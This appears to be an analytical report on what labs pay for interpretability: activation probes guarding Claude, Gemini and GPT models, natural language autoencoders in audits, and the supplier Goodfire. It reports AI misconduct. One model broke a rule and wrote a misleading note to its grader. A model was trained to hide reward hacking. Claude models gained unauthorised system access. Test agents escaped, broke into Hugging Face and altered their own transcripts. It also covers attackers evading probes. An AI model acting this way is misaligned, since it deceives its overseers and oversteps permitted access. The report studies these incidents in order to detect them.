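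Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues published *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which examined ways to reuse the main model's computation to detect harmful prompts. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They tested the detectors on harmless prompts and about 6,500 other harmful ones, including 2,500 from people who had tried to defeat earlier safeguards. They measured the share of harmful prompts each detector caught when it wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 10% of the harmless ones.

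A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which needed 0.6% as much computing as the main model. Averaging works badly when only a small part of a long prompt is harmful. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The average is only 0.06. The researchers got better results with a moving average, which they updated at each token:

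*e*ₜ = ½ × *s*ₜ + ½ × *e*ₜ₋₁

Here *s*ₜ is the score of the current token and *e*ₜ₋₁ is the previous value of the average. They used the highest value that *e* reached, about 0.9 in this example. With this change, the linear probe performed at least as well as a classifier about 2% of the main model's size.

They also copied the main model's final layer and fine-tuned the copy to label prompts as harmful or not, while the model kept using the original layer to answer users. This detector slightly outperformed a separate classifier a quarter of the main model's size. Fine-tuning more layers brought no clear improvement.

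The cheap detectors were also useful as a first filter. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per prompt and passes a share *f* of harmless prompts to a second stage that costs *c*₂, the average cost is

*c* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

If a probe costs 0.1% as much to run as the main model and passes 5% of prompts to a classifier the same size as that model, the probe and classifier together would cost 5.1% as much as the main model. Running the classifier on every prompt would cost 100% as much. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their best filters cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

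The 0.1% is their own illustrative figure, because Anthropic keeps the true costs confidential. They also acknowledge that longer training might have improved the small classifiers. Nobody had yet attacked the new detectors directly, so the study could not show how the detectors would perform against people trying to defeat them.

### From the study to Claude's safeguards

In January 2026, Anthropic announced a system that uses a probe as the first filter. The probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores each exchange while the model is writing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

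Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. They then weighted the error at each position by exp(*z*), where *z* is the averaged score, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. As a result, a low score on a harmless opening adds almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm adds a large one.

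They compared four systems. The "serious failures" below are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited test questions.

| System | Computing, relative to first design | Refusals on real traffic | Serious failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design: separate checks of question and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
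| Two classifiers in sequence, small then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. The probe accounts for only part of this saving, because newer models and better engineering had already cut the cost. If 23.7% corresponds to 100% in the table, the system would add about 6.6% without a probe and about 0.8% with one. A lab that spent $1 billion a year on serving its models would then save about $58 million a year by adding the probe. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from different models, but it is far more than the $20 million cost of a full set of tools in the earlier example.

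The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% with the original classifiers to 0.05% with the final system. But the first design in the table, which used the same approach as the original classifiers with different settings, had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two later designs without a probe refused less than the final system. In separate tests, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

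The evidence on attacks is thin too. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. The rate for the system without a probe predicts 1.7 failures in that many attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. Tests on about 7,000 stored exchanges give better evidence that the probe helps, because a probe combined with a small classifier missed fewer attacks than either did alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

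Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refusal rate comes from a month-long "shadow deployment", which usually means a system scores real conversations without blocking any. The rate therefore reflects how the probe performed on real traffic, but not necessarily what customers experienced.

### Gemini and the problem of long inputs

Google DeepMind built its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to identify because they resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only 3,175 labelled examples, nearly all of them short.

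They tested the probes on material unlike the training data. The test material included about 33,000 ordinary short prompts, harmless security questions that looked suspicious, conversations with several turns, and known jailbreaks. It also included very long prompts, of which the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The overall error in the last column covers all the tests and counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

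| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, simple average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| New design chosen for further tests | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
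| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify prompts | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The simple linear probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones. A lab that tested only short prompts would have missed this failure. The moving average that worked in Anthropic's study fixed it but caused many more false alarms, including on 75% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations.

An attention probe learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter, but it still averages over the whole prompt. MultiMax, one of Google's new designs, uses the highest score instead of an average. This catches a short harmful passage, but a long harmless prompt is more likely to contain a misleading token. Google chose a design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and then uses the highest average.

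Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. A better probe design achieved similar accuracy without that expense. Probes are cheap enough to train that the researchers could test many designs. They saved the activations once, then trained each design from 100 random starting points. They also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 designs. The best of these performed about as well as the researchers' own. The researchers warn that setting up such a search takes a lot of work, partly because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploits flaws in the scoring.

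The chosen probe was slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost less than 1/10,000 as much. On its own, it would raise too many false alarms to block users automatically. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so if one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, it would raise more than 70 false alarms for every attack it caught. People would soon stop reading the warnings, as Coverity's customers did.

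Google's system accepts a prompt with a very low probe score, flags one with a very high score, and sends anything in between to a language model, Flash. The probe and Flash together made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The best setting sent few prompts to Flash, although Kramár and colleagues give the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

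They report that their findings "informed the successful deployment" of probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't say how many conversations these probes check or how often Google blocks an answer because of them.

The number of people involved gives some idea of the fixed cost. The paper has seven authors, who thank 15 others for work on adding probes to Gemini. If all 22 had spent six months on the project at $300,000 a year each, the labour would have cost $3.3 million. Nobody outside Google knows how long they spent, but the engineering probably cost far more than the computing.

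### OpenAI adds probes to GPT-5.6

OpenAI followed in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" for Sol and Terra, the two more capable of its three new models. If a classifier detects a pattern that suggests harmful content, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate model checks it, then either resumes or blocks the answer. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, alongside older text classifiers, to pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity for closer checking.

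The cheapest model, Luna, has only the older classifiers. OpenAI doesn't give a specific reason, but says it matched its safeguards to what each model can do. It also had to train and tune the activation classifiers separately for each model. Part of the cost therefore recurs with each model, as with other interpretability tools, and may be harder to justify for a model that poses less risk.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), activation classifiers (probes) helped make GPT-5.6's safeguards more robust, and the protections for OpenAI's next model build on those improvements. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI doesn't test the probes separately or publish their cost.

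Adoption was quick compared with that of formal verification. Anthropic published its study in 2025, and by July 2026 both Google and OpenAI had disclosed probes in products. Anthropic's decision to publish probably helped, since Kramár and colleagues cite its work and tested its moving average. Each lab still had to collect its own examples and connect the probes to its own models, but it could copy the basic method for free.

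### Is this interpretability-based control?

Probes fit the definition of interpretability-based model control because they detect behaviour by reading a model's internals, and the lab acts on the result. Anthropic says its probe builds on its interpretability research. These systems also show that a lab can read activations in a working product without slowing it much. Slowdown was one of the practical obstacles to using more ambitious tools.

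But a probe explains very little. It produces a score, which a lab can use without knowing why a conversation scored highly. Researchers also have to decide in advance what the probe should detect and collect labelled examples, much as they would for fine-tuning. In Anthropic's study, retraining the final layer was itself fine-tuning, applied to a copy of part of the model. If a separate text classifier became equally cheap and accurate, a lab could switch to it without losing any understanding of its model.

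The probes in these products also mostly detect misuse by people rather than faults in the model. A block stops an answer but does not change the model. Blocking is acceptable for help with a biological weapon, which is rare and which the lab never wants to give. It would not work for flattery, because Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, and Anthropic could hardly block that many. A probe could help the lab find flattering answers to retrain on, but the lab would still correct the model by fine-tuning it.

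Determined attackers can also get past probes. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to a defence, and that language models used as monitors were vulnerable too. Anthropic argues, however, that a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its answers. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours, though OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch. These results are a reason to use probes alongside other protections, as all three labs do.

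The strongest evidence about what labs will pay is that probes can save them money. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already running separate classifiers or had a strong reason to, so a probe could replace work they would otherwise have paid for on every conversation. Intel's proofs became worth their cost in the same way, once they replaced most of its testing. A tool that explains a model's behaviour saves money in this way only if the lab is already paying people to investigate that behaviour by other means.

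## Anthropic's use of interpretability in audits and monitoring

Anthropic already pays people to look for dangerous behaviour in each new model before release. Since 2025 it has used interpretability in several of these audits. More recently it has also used interpretability to investigate incidents and monitor models in use, though its chief executive had set a larger goal.

### A target for 2027

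Dario Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he had in mind to a medical scan. A lab would scan a model for tendencies such as lying or seeking power, retrain it, and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked.

Amodei was more cautious about when such a scan would work reliably on very advanced models. He would "bet strongly" on 5 to 10 years, which means 2030 at the earliest, and he worried that extremely capable AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, at most 3% of the billion or more concepts he thought even a small model might contain.

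Amodei also gave a commercial reason to pay for interpretability. Some businesses, such as mortgage lenders in places where the law requires an explanation, can't use AI if its decisions can't be explained. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win such customers, and Amodei told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to the essay's safety argument, disputes the common view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its author used to hold that view.

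### Suppressing the signs of a test

Many safety tests place a model in an invented situation and record what it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which Claude could use for blackmail. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the situation as a test, its result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

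In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tried to remove this effect by steering. Researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations that represented suspicion of a test, suppressed them, and measured how often the model misbehaved. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, misbehaviour became more common in some tests. Suspicion therefore seems to explain part of the model's good behaviour. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this audit as their motivating example of practical interpretability.

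Anthropic used the same approach on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the calculation. Researchers wrote one prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matching prompt that did not say this. The difference between the model's activations on the two prompts gave a direction, which the researchers subtracted at every layer while running nine alignment tests. They limited the change to a tenth of the average size of activations at the middle layer, because the model's answers generally stayed coherent at that strength.

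Researchers need to compare the results with the effect of subtracting a random vector, since any disturbance to the activations might make a model behave worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests normally, in 6% when researchers subtract *v*, and in 2% when they subtract a random vector of the same size. Suspicion of a test then explains about 4 of the 5 extra percentage points.

This takes about as little work as any interpretability method. A lab has to write two prompts, and it can recompute *v* quickly for each new model. But its staff have to know in advance what they want to suppress.

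### How a natural language autoencoder works

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, are meant for auditors who have only a vague idea of what is wrong. The autoencoders describe an activation vector in text, so auditors don't have to choose a concept to look for first.

The method uses three copies of the model under study. One stays unchanged and supplies the activations. Another, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of about 500 tokens. The last copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the vector came from. It reads the description and tries to recover the vector. If *h* is the original vector and *ĥ* the recovered one, training minimises the average of

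‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

A description that omits something important makes *h* harder to recover, so the error rises. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, because the right answer is known, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and training makes the ones that led to smaller errors more likely.

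Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

share of variance explained = 1 − (average error ÷ variance of the activations)

The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where guessing the average vector scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor.

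The formula doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbalizer began producing garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising. Anthropic now first fine-tunes both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and penalises large departures from that starting point. To check whether the descriptions hid information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

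The descriptions still contain many false claims. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records as naming a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens. The reconstructor provides a partial check, because deleting a true claim usually damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect is too noisy to establish whether any one claim is true.

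### What Anthropic found in Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the wrong language long before the model started writing in it, often when nothing in the question plausibly suggested that language. This led researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Fine-tuning might have suppressed the behavior, but it would have left the faulty data in place for the next model.

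In another case, the model ignored a tool's result. Researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. They referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not think it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features affect an answer, supported this account.

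Anthropic also used the tool to check whether Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. Researchers sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned a test. The share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website.

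These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't give the true rate of suspicion. In the blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than Claude expressed openly, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens of a long answer. In other checks, the measure rose when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards suspicion and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

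A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, found something closer to dishonesty. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model didn't mention this in its written reasoning.

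### A contest between audit methods

Anthropic compared the tool with other audit methods on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately corrupted. They invented an academic paper listing 52 biases in the systems that grade AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and trained the model on documents about it. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

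An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover why the model behaved oddly. It succeeded only if it established that the model knew it was exploiting known flaws in its graders. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting, because they revealed individual quirks but not the motive behind them all.

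A lab could run the audit more than once. If each run had an independent 13% chance of finding the motive, ten runs would have a 75% chance of finding it at least once, compared with at most 26% if the chance per run were 3%. But the runs would probably miss the motive for some of the same reasons, and someone would still have to recognise the correct report among several wrong ones.

Natural language autoencoders still improved the agents' results when the agents could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the fake documents, simple searches worked well and the autoencoders added nothing. These agents did better than those with all the data, which mostly searched the later stages because they expected the cause to be there. An expensive tool may therefore be worth little if staff can guess where in the data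 to look.

The result also depended on the choice of layer. The autoencoder that revealed the motive was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located the relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not reveal it. A lab auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might have to train autoencoders on several.

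### Cheap to train once, expensive to run everywhere

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that training two copies of a model with reinforcement learning may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. They report that this stage took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips for Gemma 3 27B, or 576 chip-hours. At the $14.21 an hour used earlier for a newer chip, that would cost about $8,200. If cost grows in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times larger would cost about $820,000 for one layer. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about six minutes, so cost alone is unlikely to stop it from training a few such pairs for each major model.

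Anthropic may not have to train autoencoders from scratch for every model. It usually trains one on an early version of a model, and that autoencoder seems to work on later versions too, though the researchers did not study this carefully. Reusing it reduces the share of the work that Anthropic must redo within a family of models. Anthropic can also start the work before the model is finished, so it need not delay the release.

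Running the tool costs far more in total, because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it examines. At GPT-6 Sol's price of $10 per million tokens written, that is half a cent per token examined. Examining every token of a 2,500-token conversation would cost $12.50, while having Sol read the conversation costs about a cent and a probe costs almost nothing. Examining a sample of 50 tokens would cost 25 cents. A 10,000-token transcript, about the longest that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical to examine in full, would cost $50. These costs are affordable for an investigation but not for monitoring every conversation in a product that has hundreds of millions of them a week.

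Simpler tools may fill part of the gap. In October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described an improved "lens" for reading concepts from activations. The lens estimates how changes at a layer would affect what the model writes later, and summarizes this as a single linear calculation per layer. Because it writes no text, it needs far less computation than a natural language autoencoder.

### The change of priorities in December 2026

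On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said that over the previous year Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main focus from understanding models fully to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that labs may be losing a cheaper way to catch problems. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs use other models to check this reasoning for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute also warns that some of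 the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Security incidents are another reason for Anthropic to use interpretability. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. To correct faults like these in its models, Anthropic needs to know why a model acted as it did. Lindsey reports that the interpretability team has invested heavily in investigating this.

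A lab gains little from reading a model's activations while the model writes down everything relevant. It gains more if the model stops doing so, or if customers and governments demand an explanation after a break-in. Both developments raise *v*, the value of preventing failures that interpretability can prevent and cheaper methods cannot.

Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on its tools for translating activations into text. Lindsey acknowledges that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic therefore pays for them in addition to other safeguards.

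### How much Anthropic is spending

In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish more about where its resources go. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included its computing allocation partly because computing is among the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

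However, a breakdown of a lab's computing is a poor guide to its spending on interpretability. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a lab's disclosure, with 64% of computing for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, including safety. If that lab spent $10 billion a year on computing, the 4% would be $400 million. An $820,000 autoencoder would be 0.2% of that amount, too little to show in the figures. A lab could triple its work on interpretability without changing any published percentage.

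The categories are also disputed. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) says the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. For instance, research on why a model answers in the wrong language makes the model both safer and more useful. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that outside auditors should verify what companies report, since a company could mislabel or omit some of its computing.

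The computing cost also excludes salaries, which probably cost more. The paper on natural language autoencoders has 20 authors. If all of them had worked on it for six months at $300,000 a year, the labour would have cost $3 million. Adding the cost of one autoencoder for a very large model brings the total to about $4 million, well below the $20 million assumed in the earlier break-even example. This estimate excludes the years of earlier research, the failed experiments and the auditors' time. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than a quarter of one day's revenue.

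### Adoption or retreat

Anthropic's record supports two readings. The company may have begun to adopt interpretability seriously, since it uses the tools in audits, investigations and live monitoring, and one of them led staff to faulty training data that they could then correct. Or it may have given up the expensive goal of fully understanding its models and kept only the parts of interpretability that are useful soon.

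Both are largely right, because they concern different products. Amodei's target for 2027 was to detect most problems reliably, and a lab might manage that without explaining every mechanism. The change of priorities is therefore stronger evidence of giving up one route to the target than of giving up the target itself. But Anthropic still seems far from meeting it. Its best tool found the hidden motive in about one in seven audits of a model that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and its monitors can't yet serve as a main defence.

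Anthropic hasn't stopped basic research altogether. Lindsey's team still studies how models represent and process information, and in June Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a project on a new type of sparse autoencoder. Anthropic could afford to spend far more than it appears to, so money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. More likely, the company can't yet tell what a larger investment would achieve. According to the theory of irreversible investment, a company in that position should take small steps, and Anthropic's shift to work expected to produce useful results within 18 months looks much like that.

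### What OpenAI and Google report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report using probes to catch misuse by customers. But Anthropic also publishes detailed accounts of using interpretability to investigate how its own models behave, without knowing beforehand what it will find.

OpenAI faced such a question in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched OpenAI's 51-page report and a 91-page report by METR, which evaluates AI models. Neither contained the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR and its partner, Redwood Research, relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts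 it evaluated, though all the changes were small.

A word search can't prove that nobody at OpenAI examined the model's internals. Better tools might not have helped much. Nanda and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning, which fairly describes this case. Monitoring the model's written reasoning would also have been cheaper. OpenAI says the system it now uses for this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running at the time.

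The investigators could not try interpretability themselves. OpenAI told METR that the main model involved, a research model never intended for release, was no longer available even to its own researchers. To read a model's internals after an incident, a lab must have kept the model and be able to adapt its interpretability tools to it, so it must pay some of the cost before it knows whether it will need the tools.

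## Goodfire: interpretability bought from a supplier

A lab can avoid some of the upfront cost of interpretability by buying from a company that has already paid it. Goodfire, a start-up in San Francisco, sells interpretability software and research to organisations that train AI models. OpenAI considered buying the company in 2026, but the talks ended in a partnership.

### Spreading the cost

A supplier develops its software and methods once, at a cost of D, and then spends a further amount, m, fitting them to each customer's model. With K customers, it covers its costs if each one pays

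price = D / K + m

Suppose that of the $20 million in the earlier example, $15 million goes on development and $5 million on fitting the tools to one model. If each fix still saves $150,000, the sums are:

| Customers | Price for each | Break-even fixes for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 133 |
| 3 | $10 million | 67 |
| 10 | $6.5 million | 43 |
| 100 | $5.15 million | 34 |

Most of the saving comes from the first ten customers, because the price can't fall below m. The supplier will also want a profit. Only a handful of labs train the largest models, so a supplier that served only them might never have more customers than the second row shows. Coverity, which sold its static analyser to about 700 companies, had a much larger market.

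Coverity's customers also had the code they wanted checked, but most businesses that use AI don't have the model. A bank that uses ChatGPT sends text to OpenAI and gets text back, so it has no activations to give a supplier, however much it would pay for an explanation. Goodfire can work on open-weight models, models its customers have trained, and closed models whose owners give it access.

Ai2, a research institute, publishes its post-training data and methods as well as the weights of its finished models. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used these to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test fixes that kept the broader improvements. Goodfire could not have found those examples from the weights alone. OpenAI might have used the same kind of work to learn which of its changes had made GPT-4o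 flatter users, but only OpenAI could have given a supplier the data.

### Funding, products and customers

Goodfire began with $7 million from investors. It raised another $50 million less than a year after its founding, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Anthropic was one of the investors, and Dario Amodei called interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million more at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing its total to $209 million, according to Bloomberg's Torrence.

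That is ten times the cost of the tools in the example, and it would pay for about 700 person-years of work at $300,000 a year. But it reflects what investors expect, and neither of the two larger funding announcements includes revenue figures.

Goodfire's main product is Silico, which followed an earlier platform called Ember. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises tools for breaking a model into features and finding faults in its internal representations, and an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. According to Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico, larger customers can install it on their own computers, and Goodfire also offers consulting. A lab that installs the software itself doesn't have to send its model anywhere. In May 2026, Goodfire passed an independent security audit, which a cautious lab would probably want to see before giving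 a supplier access.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute and Prima Mente as partners. The partnership with the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, is the best documented. Patrick Hsu, the institute's co-founder, credits Goodfire's tools with extracting new biological concepts from its DNA model, Evo 2, though his statement appears in Goodfire's own announcement. Goodfire says it and Prima Mente found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying what a biological model had learned.

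These customers want to discover things a model has learned that they don't already know. Their gain is a commercial side benefit, like the faster databases Amazon got from formal verification. Such benefits can keep a supplier in business and fund methods that AI labs later use, but they are weak evidence about whether the labs themselves will pay to control their models.

Goodfire's claims about control rest on its own tests. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* reports that using a model's internals to guide its training cut hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by 58%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Each intervention cost about a ninetieth as much as using a second language model as judge. If the judge cost 0.9 cents per intervention, as GPT-6 Sol would for a typical conversation, Goodfire's method would save about $8,900 per million interventions. A lab that needed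 ten million interventions would save only $89,000, so a supplier charging millions of dollars would have to offer better results as well as lower costs.

Another product of Goodfire's research is closer to what labs already buy. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presented probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A lab could run these probes throughout training, when the model produces far more answers than people could read.

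### Recording a trillion-parameter model overnight

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives an unusually detailed account of one early step in this work, recording a model's activations. It explains how Goodfire's engineers adapted SGLang, a free program for running large models efficiently, to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Goodfire did not need permission because the model's weights are open.

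SGLang gets its speed by keeping the chips busy. It joins text from unrelated requests into one long batch, cuts long documents into pieces, and spreads the model over eight GPUs. All of this makes it hard to tell which activation belongs to which word. The engineers therefore did four things:

1. They ran the model only on text that already existed, because it can process many tokens of such text at once but must write new text one token at a time.
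2. They copied the activations at a point where the eight chips had just combined their results, so they didn't have to reassemble them.
3. They put each copy in a spare area of the chip's own memory, and a separate process moved it out later, so the model never had to wait.
4. They sorted the activations back into their original documents before writing them to disk.

With this system, a group of eight GPUs, called a node, processed 14,000 tokens a second. Goodfire wanted 3 billion tokens at one layer and used ten nodes:

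time = 3,000,000,000 ÷ (14,000 × 10) ≈ 21,400 seconds, or about 6 hours

computing = 10 nodes × 8 GPUs × 6 hours = 480 GPU-hours

Goodfire gives no price and doesn't name the chip. The run would cost about $6,800 at $14.21 an hour, the 2026 B200 rate used earlier, or under $600 at $1.20 an hour, the rate for older chips in the fine-tuning example. Storing the compressed activations, about 33 terabytes, would cost $660 a month at $20 per terabyte.

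Goodfire says a simpler method would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware. That is about 13,400 GPU-hours, or $191,000 at the higher rate, so the engineering saved roughly $184,000 on a single run. If three engineers spent three months on it at $300,000 a year each, their work cost $225,000, which the savings from two runs would cover. A lab that studies one model a year might not find that worthwhile, but a supplier with several customers would recover the cost quickly.

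The $6,800 covers only the recording, not the engineers' time, the trial runs or the work of choosing the text. Goodfire then had to train a sparse autoencoder, find out what its features meant and test them. The average autoencoder in the large suite estimated earlier costs $22,000, more than three times as much as this recording. Recording every layer of a 60-layer model this way would take about 2 petabytes of storage, at $40,000 a month, and writing that much data would probably slow the run.

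Goodfire used the finished autoencoder to steer Kimi's written reasoning while the model was producing it. The company points out that prompts generally change a model's answer but not the reasoning behind it. Its account gives examples of steering but doesn't compare it with prompting or fine-tuning, both of which did better than autoencoders in AxBench. The project therefore shows that size is no longer much of an obstacle to reading a model's activations, but not how much a lab gains by reading them.

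### Can people read the neurons directly?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if researchers could understand a model without a second network. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly can. The paper is about individual neurons, units inside the model's layers that each produce a single number for each token.

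Researchers turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks researchers, including himself, misread such cases. He now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape shared by cats' faces and car fronts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the network's design, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer made sense.

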